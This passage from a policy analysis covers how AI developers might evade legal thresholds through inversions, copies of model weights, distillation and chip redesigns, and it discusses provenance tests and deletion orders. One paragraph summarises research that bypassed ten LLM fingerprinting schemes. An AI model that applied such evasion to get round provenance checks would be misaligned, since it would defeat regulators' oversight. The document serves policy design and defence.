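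### How companies responded

Each change stopped one kind of deal, and companies moved on to another. Before 2004, a company could set up a foreign subsidiary and make it the parent. The 80% test largely ended that. Some companies then used the exception for substantial business activities abroad, which at one point required only 10% of a group's activity to be in the new home country. *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers* (Marples and Gravelle, 2021) reports that the Treasury effectively closed that option in 2012 by raising the figure to 25%. Other companies merged with existing foreign businesses, which the St. Louis Fed's *A Look at Corporate Inversions, Inside and Out* describes as a way around the business activities test.

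The effect of the Treasury's later rules is clearest in the deals companies announced and then dropped. In 2014, ten companies with about $300 billion in assets announced that they were considering inversions. The Treasury gave notice of new rules that September, and the Congressional Budget Office found that only four of the ten completed their deals. Foreign companies bought three of the other six, which affected those three companies' taxes much as an inversion would have.

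But companies proposed at least 14 more inversions between the notice and January 2017, and completed 11 of them by the end of 2016. This suggests that the notice mainly disrupted deals designed before companies knew about it. Marples and Gravelle found that many of the later deals kept the old shareholders' stake below 60%. As late as 2018, the Ohio company Dana planned a merger that would have done the same.

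The 2016 rules probably had a larger effect. Pfizer and Allergan called off their merger within days. Marples and Gravelle report that acquisitions of American businesses from Ireland, a popular destination for inversions, fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017. They consider the Treasury's rules an important factor. Changes after 2017 are harder to attribute to the rules, because Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% that year and companies had less reason to leave. Bad publicity also stopped some inversions, and Pfizer's earlier attempt to merge with AstraZeneca failed because the companies couldn't agree.

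Even so, the record supports rules that a regulator can update. The Treasury repeatedly changed what counted towards Section 7874's percentages, while the percentages themselves stayed the same.

### How S. 4825 adapts the rules to AI companies

The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825), a U.S. Senate bill introduced on 18 June 2026, would apply a stricter version of section 7874, the inversion rule, to AI companies. The bill would take half the shares of each company it taxes. It covers "any corporation", but collecting shares from a foreign company would be difficult. The inversion rule would help by treating some foreign parent companies as American.

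The rule in the U.S. Senate bill would apply when a foreign company acquires substantially all of a covered AI company's properties and either of two tests is met. The first is met if the AI company's former shareholders hold more than 50% of the foreign company. The second is met if the group's management is mainly in the United States and at least 25% of its employees, pay, assets or income is there. According to Marples and Gravelle, President Biden's budget proposal for 2022 had a similar rule, based on more than 50% ownership or US management, that would have applied to all companies.

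The ownership test would have covered the Pfizer deal, in which Pfizer's shareholders would have held 56%. The management test covers cases in which the original company's shareholders hold less. For example, a developer's shareholders might take 45% of a Swiss company whose senior managers all stay in San Francisco. If 30% of the employees are also in the United States, the Swiss company counts as American. Under the bill, the senior managers are the people who make the daily decisions, whatever their job titles.

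The bill would also let the Treasury tighten these tests but not weaken them. A company escapes the inversion rule if it has substantial business activities in its new home country, under the standard in force on 18 January 2017. The Treasury could raise that standard, and it could reduce the 25% figure for American activity.

### Shrinking before the tax, and paying in new shares

S. 4825 covers a company that is in the AI business "for any taxable year" beginning after 2025, if its AI receipts exceed $200 million in the calendar year when that tax year starts. On a broad reading, one year above the threshold would cover the company permanently. A developer with $250 million in AI receipts in 2026 could not then escape coverage by shrinking to $150 million in 2027, before the law took effect. But "any" could mean that the test applies separately to each year. The bill should specify that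 a company stays covered after one qualifying year, if that is the intention.

The bill also borrows a tax rule that counts a predecessor's receipts. That rule could cover a new company that takes over a developer's whole business, but the bill doesn't specify whether a company that takes over a third of the business is a successor.

Companies would have to pay the tax in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 for the government, not hand over 50 existing ones. The new shares would have to match the company's existing mix of share classes, so it couldn't pay only in non-voting shares. If it later issued 40 shares to investors or employees, it would owe the government another 40, so that it couldn't gradually dilute the government's half.

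The provision on share buybacks goes too far. Under the bill, buybacks don't reduce the number of shares used to calculate the tax. If a company with 100 shares buys back 40, it has 60 left but still owes 100 new ones. The government would then hold 100 of 160 shares, or 62.5%, although the bill sets its stake at 50%. The provision has no time limit either, so it could count a buyback from ten years ago. A 36-month lookback would be enough to stop companies from shrinking their share count just before the tax.

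### Transfers that S. 4825 would miss

If the sister companies in the first table were abroad, the bill's inversion rule would probably miss all three evasive transfers. A sale of 40% of a developer's assets is not "substantially all" of them, and neither are eight transfers totaling 32%. A developer that transfers a copy of its weights keeps all the assets it had before.

According to the Congressional Budget Office, some companies used to invert by spinning off part of their business to a foreign company, which therefore didn't acquire substantially all of their properties. The Treasury stopped those deals with guidance in 2014. Under section 7874's purpose test, the Treasury could also disregard a transfer that a developer made to keep a later sale below "substantially all". The purpose test wouldn't help if the developer sold 40% of its business abroad and kept the rest. An AI bill should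 cover the transfer of a frontier model, or of a set share of a developer's research, even if the developer keeps most of its business.

A start-up with $150 million in receipts could also escape the rule by moving abroad before it grew, because the rule applies only if the American company is already a covered AI company. A larger company could use the exception for foreign business. If 30% of its employees, pay, assets and income were in Ireland and the other 70% in the United States, an Irish parent would not count as American, even if all its managers were in California.

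The presumption of a plan also has a gap, because the bill applies it to the 50% ownership test but not to the management test. If a foreign company bought an American developer, ran it from London for 18 months, and then moved the managers to New York, the government would have to prove that the purchase and the move were part of one plan.

The bill's separation requirement creates another opportunity for evasion. AI companies would have 90 days to separate from their other businesses, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, and the tax would then apply only to the company that held the AI business. A technology group could therefore move cash, patents and general-purpose software into the other company before the government took its half. The bill has no lookback period or magnitude test for these transfers. It could adopt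 the Treasury's approach to unusual distributions and add back anything the AI business transferred for less than a fair price in the three years before the separation.

### Purpose tests as a backstop

A purpose test can cover transfers that its drafters did not predict. Under Rule 801.90, the anti-avoidance rule for American merger reporting, companies must disregard any transaction or "device" they use to avoid reporting a merger, and apply the law to the substance of the deal. In one of the rule's examples, two large companies want to form a joint venture. One sets up an almost empty company and sells half of it to the other for a trivial sum. Both then put in the real money. Each step is exempt from reporting, even though the joint venture as a whole must be reported.

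A similar rule could catch the 40% sale, the eight transfers and the copied weights in the first table, but it wouldn't catch the licence. It wouldn't need a percentage or date. But it would work only if the regulator could show why each developer had acted, and that takes time. The FTC didn't settle its case over Edwards Lifesciences' 2024 purchase of JC Medical until July 2026.

Some cases are easier because the company has no other explanation for what it did. Ezel's *Chief Counsel Advice 202501008* (2025) summarises advice from the tax authority's lawyers about a group that formed a new corporation whose first tax year began in December 2018. The group argued that a new tax therefore did not apply to its income from January to November. It offered no business reason for the arrangement, and the lawyers advised that the tax authority could use a purpose test to apply the tax to that income.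 An AI developer would usually have a documented reason, such as a board paper about efficiency or local data laws.

The wording of a purpose test determines how much a regulator has to prove. Under section 7874, avoidance need only be "a principal purpose", so a company can't escape the rule just by also having a business reason. A test that required avoidance to be the sole purpose would almost never apply to a well-advised company.

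*Ratzlaf v. United States* shows that a prosecution can fail even when the purpose is obvious, if the law also requires proof of another mental state. The gambler who bought cheques at one bank after another was plainly avoiding the reports, but the statute punished only "willful" violations, and the Supreme Court held, five to four, that prosecutors had to prove he knew doing so was illegal. The majority pointed out that someone might keep deposits small for fear of burglars, or to hide money from a former spouse.

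An AI developer could similarly avoid reporting a transfer because it feared its trade secrets would leak. It would still be avoiding the report, so a civil rule should depend only on whether the developer meant to stay below the threshold.

Other countries make purpose easier to prove by inferring it from observable facts. Australia's general anti-avoidance rule for income tax relies on the purpose a reasonable person would infer from facts such as a scheme's timing, form and financial results. An AI regulator could look at whether a transfer fell just below a limit, whether the same people kept running the assets, and whether the developer took the assets back once the lookback period ended. It could then reach a conclusion without direct evidence of intent, such as an incriminating email.

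General anti-avoidance rules also need limits, because nearly every large company considers regulation when it plans a deal. Britain's rule covers only tax arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable. The tax authority has to prove this, after getting an opinion from an independent panel. A similar rule for AI would not apply to a developer that simply cut its training run to stay below a threshold.

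### Shifting the burden of proof

A rebuttable presumption is a compromise between a fixed rule and a purpose test. It might apply, for example, whenever a developer moves more than 10% of its assets to a sister company.

Suppose developers make 100 transfers above the limit, 30 of them to evade it. The regulator can prove intent to evade in only 12 of those 30. Developers can document their reasons for 60 of the 70 honest transfers, and they invent convincing reasons for 4 of the evasive ones.

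| Rule | Evasive transfers caught | Evasive transfers missed | Honest transfers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose test, regulator must prove evasion | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Presumption, developer must disprove evasion | 26 | 4 | 10 |
| Fixed rule, no exceptions | 30 | 0 | 70 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the right test depends on the consequences for a developer that is caught. Catching 70 honest transfers does little harm if the law only adds the transferred assets back to the developer's total or requires a short notice, but even 10 mistakes may be too many if it imposes a large fine or blocks the transfer.

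The Treasury rejected a rebuttable presumption for unusual distributions because the IRS would have struggled to establish the purpose of each payout, even if companies had to explain themselves first. This is a serious objection, since officials would still have to judge whether a company's explanation was true. The difficulty wasn't the number of cases, as the Congressional Budget Office counted only 60 inversions in 33 years. The Treasury also doubted that the purpose test would be an effective backstop if the fixed limits were looser.

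The objection is weaker for AI transfers if the law limits which explanations count. A developer could rebut the presumption by showing that the recipient had independent managers, paid a market price, and gave the developer no continuing rights to the assets. Those facts are much easier to check than the board's motives. The law could keep the purpose test for the rare transfer that met all these conditions but still looked like evasion.

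The drafter also has to specify whether the developer must persuade the court or only produce some evidence. In federal civil cases, a presumption normally requires the party it is used against only to produce evidence, and the burden of persuasion stays where it was. A developer could then file an executive's statement about local data laws, and the regulator would still have to prove evasion. To prevent this, a federal law should expressly put the burden of persuasion on the developer, so that it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. California law recognises both kinds of presumption, so a California bill should specify which one it means.

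A rule can also divide the burden of proof. Under Canada's general anti-avoidance rule, the taxpayer has to refute the claim that it entered the transaction to avoid tax, while the government has to show that the transaction abused the law. For AI, the developer would explain why it made the transfer, since the developer has the documents, and the regulator would explain how the transfer defeated the threshold's purpose.

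None of this can apply to criminal charges, because the US Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. A law that made evasion a crime could use the presumption to decide whether the developer was covered, but a prosecutor would still have to prove the developer's intent.

Presumptions leave honest developers less certain than fixed rules do. A developer planning to move 12% of its assets to a new subsidiary wouldn't know whether its reasons were good enough until the regulator had examined them. The regulator could remove much of this uncertainty by ruling on transfers in advance. The developer would describe the transfer and submit its evidence, and a favourable ruling would bind the regulator as long as the facts were accurate and didn't change.

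## Rules for model weights, which can be copied

Suppose a Californian developer has AI assets worth $10 billion, including a model that cost $2 billion to build. It licenses the weights to an affiliate in Singapore, which downloads a copy and starts selling access to the model. Because the developer keeps the original, a test based on its loss values the transfer at zero, even though the affiliate would have had to spend about $2 billion to reproduce the model.

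The inversion rule in section 7874 probably wouldn't cover it either, since American tax law generally treats a nonexclusive licence as a way of earning royalties, not as a sale.

Six months later, the developer could delete its own copy. Deleting a file doesn't transfer it to anyone, so the model would have moved from California to Singapore in two steps, neither of which counts as a transfer of property. A law could prevent this without a lookback period by treating a developer that gives up its last copy as having transferred the model to any company in its group that still holds one.

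### What transfer rules assume

Legislators wrote most transfer rules for assets like factories, shares and cash. A company that sells a factory loses what the buyer gains, so a regulator can measure the sale by either the loss or the gain. A developer that gives someone a copy of its weights still has the weights, so its loss differs from the recipient's gain. The gap is widest in the most suspicious transfers, those to the developer's own affiliates, because the developer loses nothing when the profits go to the same owners. If it gives a copy to a rival, it may at least lose customers.

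A factory also has one location and usually one owner. The weights in the example are on servers in California and Singapore, and probably in backups elsewhere. One company may own the rights to a model while another holds the files and a third runs them for customers, so a rule that depends on who owns the model can miss a company that runs it without owning it. Ownership is also uncertain because copyright may not protect numbers set by a training algorithm, so developers rely heavily on trade secrets and contracts.

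Finally, many transfer rules assume the recipient can give the asset back. When a bankruptcy trustee recovers a payment, the creditor no longer has the money. But the Singapore affiliate could return the weights and keep a copy, and nothing in the returned file would reveal this. Outsiders can also obtain a copy. In January 2024, a model made by the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Cancelling the customer's licence would not have removed the model from the internet.

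### The RAISE Act's transfer clause

The RAISE bill introduced in the New York State Assembly in 2025 included a rule for model transfers. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the recipient would become the "large developer" and take on the law's duties. An amended version in the State Senate had the same clause.

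The Californian developer kept its rights, so under this clause it would have remained responsible for the model. That is sensible, since a developer shouldn't be able to escape its duties by licensing a copy. But the affiliate would have had no duties, even though it was running the model and selling access to it.

The clause was also too generous to developers that sold all their rights. A developer could have sold them to an affiliate with no safety staff and argued that the affiliate was now the only responsible company. It could even have kept the weights on its own servers, because the clause dealt only with rights and didn't require the seller to delete anything.

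The 2026 amendment, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, removed the transfer clause when it repealed and replaced the whole article. Duties now fall on whoever trained the model, so the seller remains a frontier developer after a sale, and a buyer that does no training of its own doesn't become one.

The amended law requires large frontier developers to renew a disclosure statement when a frontier model changes owner, but licensing a copy to Singapore doesn't change the owner, and the statement doesn't have to list who holds copies. The state office that administers the law could add that requirement, because it can make rules and require more reporting. California's agency doesn't have such broad power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

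Two other provisions might cover the affiliate, though neither is reliable. The law's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could argue that the developer and its affiliate count as one developer. The law also sets a fine of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement. But the law never defines that term, and only large frontier developers have to file the statement.

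The amendment also weakened the rule on stolen weights. Under the Assembly bill, a developer had to report the theft or accidental release of weights within 72 hours if the incident clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, unauthorised access to weights or their theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The legislature should restore the earlier rule, because a thief could make any number of copies before anyone is hurt, and the first few hours after a theft may be the only chance to stop the weights from spreading.

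### The American export control on weights

The US government's most detailed attempt to control model weights was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, which was issued in the last days of the Biden administration. It created an export category, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting these weights to any country required a licence unless an exception applied.

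The Bureau planned to refuse most applications. It argued that a terrorist group could gain permanent access to everything an advanced model can do by obtaining its weights. It also pointed out that anyone can copy weights with basic computer technology, so even one diversion would make their spread hard to stop.

An export control works better for copies than a loss-based test, because sending a copy abroad is an export even if the sender keeps the original. The developer in the example would have needed a licence or an exception to send the weights to Singapore. The main exception covered companies whose ultimate parent was in the United States or one of 18 listed allies. These companies could hold weights in most of the world, though not in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. Singapore was not on the list, but the affiliate could have used the exception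 because its parent was American. An independent Singaporean company would have faced a presumption of denial.

The exception came with security conditions, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces. Under one of them, if someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the company had to restrict that interface to a narrow set of functions, such as answering prompts. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, so extracting it in six months requires an average of only about 127 kilobytes per second, which is slower than most home internet connections.

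The rule also covered some weights that data centres abroad had produced with controlled American chips, including those of fine-tuned or quantized models. Quantizing a model means storing its weights with fewer digits, which makes the file smaller and needs little or no training. Without this provision, a company could have quantized a controlled model and called the result a new one.

The rule didn't restrict remote access, so foreign customers could keep using American models over the internet. This was reasonable because a developer can cut off a customer's access but can't recall a copy of the weights.

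On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not completed the rescission. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) also reported no formal rescission. The control on weights is useful as a model for drafting, but without enforcement there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

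### Four ways to cover the recipient

The simplest alternative is to put duties on everyone who holds or runs a covered model. The Singapore affiliate would have duties because it has a copy, regardless of who owned the rights or how much the copy was worth. The drawback is that the rule would also cover cloud companies, outside testers and anyone who had downloaded published weights.

A law could reduce this burden by matching each duty to what the holder controls. A cloud company that stores encrypted weights would have to keep them secure and report a theft. A company that sells access would also have to maintain the safeguards and report incidents. The developer would still have to test the original model, so five holders wouldn't have to repeat the same tests.

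Another option is to make duties follow derived models, which would cover the affiliate if it fine-tuned its copy and sold it under another name. The Assembly's RAISE bill did this for distillation by treating a student of a frontier model as a frontier model too. Its definition had three gaps:

- The student had to be smaller than its teacher, so a student of the same size did not count.
- It covered only "supervised" learning, so a developer could argue that reinforcement learning with the teacher as judge was exempt.
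- It covered students of models that were themselves over the compute and cost thresholds, but not students of those students.

The amended law dropped distilled models altogether. A better definition would cover any model trained substantially on a covered model's weights or outputs, through any number of generations. But duties could then extend down a chain of models indefinitely, including to small ones with few of the original's abilities. The law could let a developer end these duties by showing, through tests of the kind used for capability thresholds, that the derived model lacks the abilities that concern the legislature.

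A drafter who wants to keep a magnitude test could treat a copy as a full transfer and value it by what the recipient gains. The copy in the example would then count as $2 billion, or 20% of the developer's assets, which is above a 10% limit. The value should be what it would cost to train an equivalent model on the date of the transfer. If that cost halves every year, a copy made two years later would be worth $500 million, or 5% of the same assets.

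But this measure gives the wrong result if a regulator adds up copies. Five affiliates with one copy each would together have gained $10 billion, which is 100% of the developer's assets, although the developer still has everything it started with. The recipient's gain is a good way to decide whether the recipient should have duties, but a poor measure of how much the developer has shrunk.

The last option is joint liability, which would let a regulator pursue the sender or the recipient for a violation by either. The Assembly bill had a limited version that would have required courts to hold affiliates jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability and that structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or other remedies. Because both conditions had to be met, the provision would probably not have covered an affiliate that could pay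 its own fines and obey a court order. The amended law has no equivalent.

Automatic joint liability between affiliates would be easier to apply. Extending it to every buyer would be too harsh, because a developer can't supervise an independent company forever and would either charge for the risk or refuse to sell. A law could end the seller's liability for the buyer's conduct once the seller has notified the regulator and given up control of the model and any income from it.

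The table applies each option to four recipients, assuming that the original is a covered model.

| Recipient | Duties on holders | Duties follow derived models | Copy valued by recipient's gain | Joint liability for affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate running an exact copy | Covered | Covered if exact copies count | Covered | Covered |
| Unrelated cloud company storing encrypted weights | Security and theft reports only | Not covered | Not covered, since it can't use the model | Not covered |
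| Affiliate selling a small distilled student | Not covered unless the student is a covered model | Covered | Covered only if using the teacher's outputs counts as a transfer | Covered |
| Unrelated start-up fine-tuning published weights | Covered unless the law exempts published weights | Covered unless the law exempts published weights | Not covered, since anyone can get the weights free | Not covered |

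Duties on whoever holds the weights, together with joint liability between affiliates, would deal with the Singapore copy with fairly little burden. The student model requires duties that extend to derived models, which depend on being able to prove where a model came from.

### Proving that one model came from another

In 2024, a small team that included Stanford students released a model called Llama 3-V. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest noticed that it could read ancient Chinese characters from a set of bamboo slips. They had trained their own model to do this using unpublished data, and the two models made the same mistakes. Members of the team apologised and withdrew Llama 3-V.

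Most cases won't have such a clue, so researchers have developed statistical tests. The most reliable ones compare the models' weights. Training starts from random numbers, and two models that started from different numbers end up with weights that differ in recognisable ways. Sally Zhu, Ahmed Ahmed, Rohith Kuditipudi and Percy Liang used these differences in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) to examine all 210 pairs among 21 open models, and correctly identified every pair that shared an origin. They also designed a second test for models that someone has tried to disguise. It still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch.

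A regulator that can't see the weights has to compare two models' answers to tell whether one was derived from the other. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena checked whether a suspect model agreed with its supposed parent more often than unrelated models did. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the models they identified as derived really were, and they found 80% to 90% of all the derived models. The models tested had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models these laws target.

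Even a good test produces many false positives if derived models are rare. Suppose a regulator checks 1,000 models, of which 10 are derived from a covered model. If the test catches 85% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag about 8 or 9 derived models and 10 unrelated ones. The regulator could use these results to choose which models to inspect, but they aren't accurate enough to justify fining anyone.

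Developers can also plant a fingerprint by training a model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. Anshul Nasery and colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) and bypassed all of them while keeping the models useful. Finding a fingerprint is strong evidence of copying, but a model may still be a copy if a test finds none.

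Most fingerprinting research also assumes that the original developer wants to catch whoever copied its model. In the Singapore example, the developer sent the copy itself, so it has no reason to plant a fingerprint or reveal the secret prompt. The law would have to require developers to keep a reference copy of each covered model and let the regulator compare it with suspected derivatives. Keeping the reference copy at the developer's site would avoid creating another place to steal it from.

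Distillation is harder to prove because the student model can start from its own random weights, so comparing its weights with the teacher's may reveal no link. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues found that a student picks up traces of a statistical watermark in its teacher's text, even if only 5% of its training text is watermarked. But a developer helping its own affiliate could leave the watermark out.

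Training records are probably the best evidence in these cases. A company that trained a large model independently will have logs, saved intermediate versions and computing bills. A positive statistical test could therefore create a presumption that the model is derived, which the company could rebut by producing those records. An honest developer could do this easily, while a company that had started from someone else's weights would have to fake records of months of training.

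### What deletion orders have achieved

If a transfer turns out to be evasive, a regulator may want to undo it. The closest precedents for weights are orders from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that require companies to delete algorithms as well as the data behind them. The cases concern privacy and consumer protection, not evasion of a threshold:

- In 2019, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete data it had taken deceptively from Facebook users, and any algorithms that originated from it. The company had already filed for bankruptcy.
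- In 2021, the photo app company Everalbum had to delete face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos.
- In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built with data it had illegally collected from children, and to pay $1.5 million.
- In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete customers' images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies to do the same.

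These orders handle derived models well. The Everalbum order covered any model developed "in whole or in part" with the photos, so the company couldn't keep a model by training it a little further. The Rite Aid order also covered images held by other companies, and an order about weights would likewise have to cover copies held by others.

Deletion orders are weaker as a way of making a model disappear. Everalbum had to confirm in writing that it had deleted its models, but an inspector can check only the computers that a company discloses. Orders can also come too late. By the time the FTC announced the settlement, Everalbum had renamed itself Paravision and released a new face recognition model that, it said, did not use the app's photos. Losing the old models probably did it little harm. Similarly, if a case about frontier weights took two years, the model would be obsolete by the time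 the company was ordered to delete it.

An order in the Singapore case should cover the copy, any backups, and any models derived from it, and should require the affiliate to name everyone it has sent the weights to. An American regulator could enforce the order through the parent company in California, but would have much less power over an unrelated foreign buyer.

Since nobody can prove that a copy no longer exists, an order should also forbid the affiliate to use the model and take away the revenue the affiliate has earned from it. The affiliate could easily keep a file secret, but it would struggle to sell access to a frontier model secretly because customers have to know about the service. These measures would therefore remove most of the commercial reason for the transfer, though they would do little to stop someone who wanted to use the weights for an attack.

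### Published weights

A lookback period can't undo the publication of weights. A law can still punish the publisher or require it to report incidents, but it can't take the model away from everyone who has downloaded it. Weights can also escape the developer's control after a limited release. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later a copy was circulating online. Meta sent takedown requests, but people kept sharing it.

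The diffusion rule exempted published weights. A developer could have put its weights on the internet for everyone, even if it would probably have been refused a licence to send them to one company in Brazil. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that American export regulations don't apply to published software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now, partly because it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

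The exemption also covered unpublished models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published one. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, an unpublished model trained with 2.5 × 10^26 would not need a licence. There is little point in guarding weights when equally good ones are freely available, but the exemption also meant that one company could end the controls on many other developers' models by publishing its own.

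The rule did cover some closed models that companies built from published ones, but two law firms described the limit differently. ArentFox Schiff described it as 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gave the 25% as a share of total training operations.

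Suppose the most advanced open model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and a company adds 6 × 10^25. Under the first reading, the limit is 5 × 10^25, so the new model is controlled. Under the second reading, the limit is about 6.7 × 10^25 if the total includes the added training, so the model is exempt. A law with a percentage test should include a worked example to prevent such disagreements.

American policy still mostly does not restrict published weights. In 2024, NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, advised the government to monitor open models, compare the evidence with set thresholds, and change its approach if the risks became significant enough. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary system for reviewing AI models, and it apparently excludes open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

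Rules on open release have to apply before the weights are published. A legislature could require the developer to test the model with its refusals removed and to offer remote access for a few months before releasing the weights. If serious problems appeared during that time, the developer could still withdraw the model. This would delay researchers and small companies that need the weights themselves.

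Any exemption for published weights should also exclude the publisher's own affiliates. Otherwise, a developer could publish an older model that no longer earned much, and its Singapore affiliate could download it and claim the same exemption as any member of the public.

### What a developer cannot copy

Besides weights, an AI business needs customers, chips to serve them, staff who understand the model, and continuing access to data. A developer that moves these to an affiliate no longer has them, so ordinary lookback periods and magnitude tests work for such transfers.

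Chips are the easiest to count. According to AGORA, the diffusion rule would have required approved data centre companies to report the advanced chips at each facility twice a year. An inspector could check such a report by visiting the building. A developer could also report its copies of a model, but an inspector couldn't tell whether the list was complete.

Staff are nearly as easy to trace, because an engineer who works full-time in Singapore isn't working in California, and payroll records give the date of the move. A company can copy a dataset as easily as weights, but a continuing supply of users' conversations or a publisher's new articles depends on contracts that someone can end. Customers leave a clear record because their payments switch from one company to another.

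A law could use these assets to determine whether a developer that copies its weights to an affiliate has also moved its business there. It could presume that the business had moved, and count the full value of the model, if the developer also moved more than 10% of its research staff, computing capacity or revenue to the affiliate within 24 months before or after sending the weights. A Singapore affiliate that took over customers who provided 30% of the developer's revenue would meet this test. An affiliate that stored the weights only as a backup would not, but it would still have to keep them secure.

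This approach doesn't work for dangerous capabilities, because someone who wants to misuse a model needs very little of the business around it. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte. A server with eight chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, can hold one copy and run it for a small group. If misuse of a model's weights would be dangerous, the law should therefore apply to the first copy that leaves the developer, even if no chips, staff or customers go with it.

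## How companies restructured around US chip export controls

Chips are much easier to count than copies of model weights, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China. In practice, companies have avoided these controls more than any other AI threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, has amended them repeatedly as chip designers, subsidiaries and data centres found ways to stay outside them. Much of this was legal at the time, or at least looked legal, and BIS itself created one of the biggest loopholes.

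### Chips designed just below the limits

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached limits on both processing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both, scoring 4,992 for processing against a limit of 4,800 and exchanging data at exactly the limit of 600 gigabytes per second. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later made the H800, a similarly modified version of the faster H100, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

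Nvidia did this openly and broke no rule, but the A800 kept most of the capability that the limits were meant to restrict. Slower connections between chips make it harder to train one model on thousands of them, though good software can offset much of the loss. The rule had the same weakness as SB 1047's joint test of compute and cost.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection-speed limit and added one on performance density, which is a chip's processing score divided by its area in square millimetres. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that BIS wanted to stop buyers from getting the same power out of a larger number of smaller chips. Suppose a 600 mm² chip scores 6,000. A designer could cut it into three chips that score 2,000 each, well below 4,800, but each would have an area of 200 mm² and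 the density would still be 10. The density limit is 5.92, so the rule covers the small chips too. It works like an aggregation rule, except that nobody has to track how many chips each customer buys. (The density limit applies only to chips that score at least 1,600, so very small chips still escape.)

BIS also created what Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* calls a "gray zone" of weaker chips that exporters might have to report before shipping. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed below the zone as well. It scored 2,368, and the zone started at 2,400 for chips of its density.

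The H20 is harder to classify than the A800. It has about 85% less processing performance than the H100, so for training it looks more like lawful planning than avoidance. But it has more memory than the original H100, and faster memory, and how fast a model generates text often depends more on memory than on processing. Its performance for running models therefore fell by much less than 85%.

BIS sent Nvidia a private letter on 9 April 2025 requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China, even though the chip scored 32 points below the grey zone. According to National Law Review, the only public record of the letter was Nvidia's filing to investors, and the company took a $5.5 billion charge. The government reversed its position that July. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS agreed to consider sales of the H200, which scores almost seven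 times as high as the H20. The conditions include capping shipments to China at half of those to American customers and requiring cloud companies that receive the chips to promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on them.

### Subsidiaries of listed companies

BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive American goods. Until September 2025, the restrictions applied only to companies that BIS had named, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The "Affiliates Rule" extended them automatically to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). It counted indirect holdings and added together the stakes of different listed owners (Lowenstein Sandler, *One-Year Suspension of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities*). If one listed company held 30% of a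 chip buyer and another held 25%, the buyer was covered. If the second then sold 6 percentage points to an unlisted investor, the total fell to 49% and the buyer was no longer covered.

The 50% rule was in force for only six weeks, from 29 September to 9 November 2025, which was too short to show how many companies would have sold shares to get below 50%. The United States suspended it for a year as part of a trade deal, not because of how BIS had drafted it. In exchange, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) reports. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026, but PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* reports that BIS has extended it, so the rule is still not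 in force.

The suspension doesn't free Chinese subsidiaries to buy advanced chips, because the chip controls have an ownership test of their own.

### The year of doubt about overseas subsidiaries

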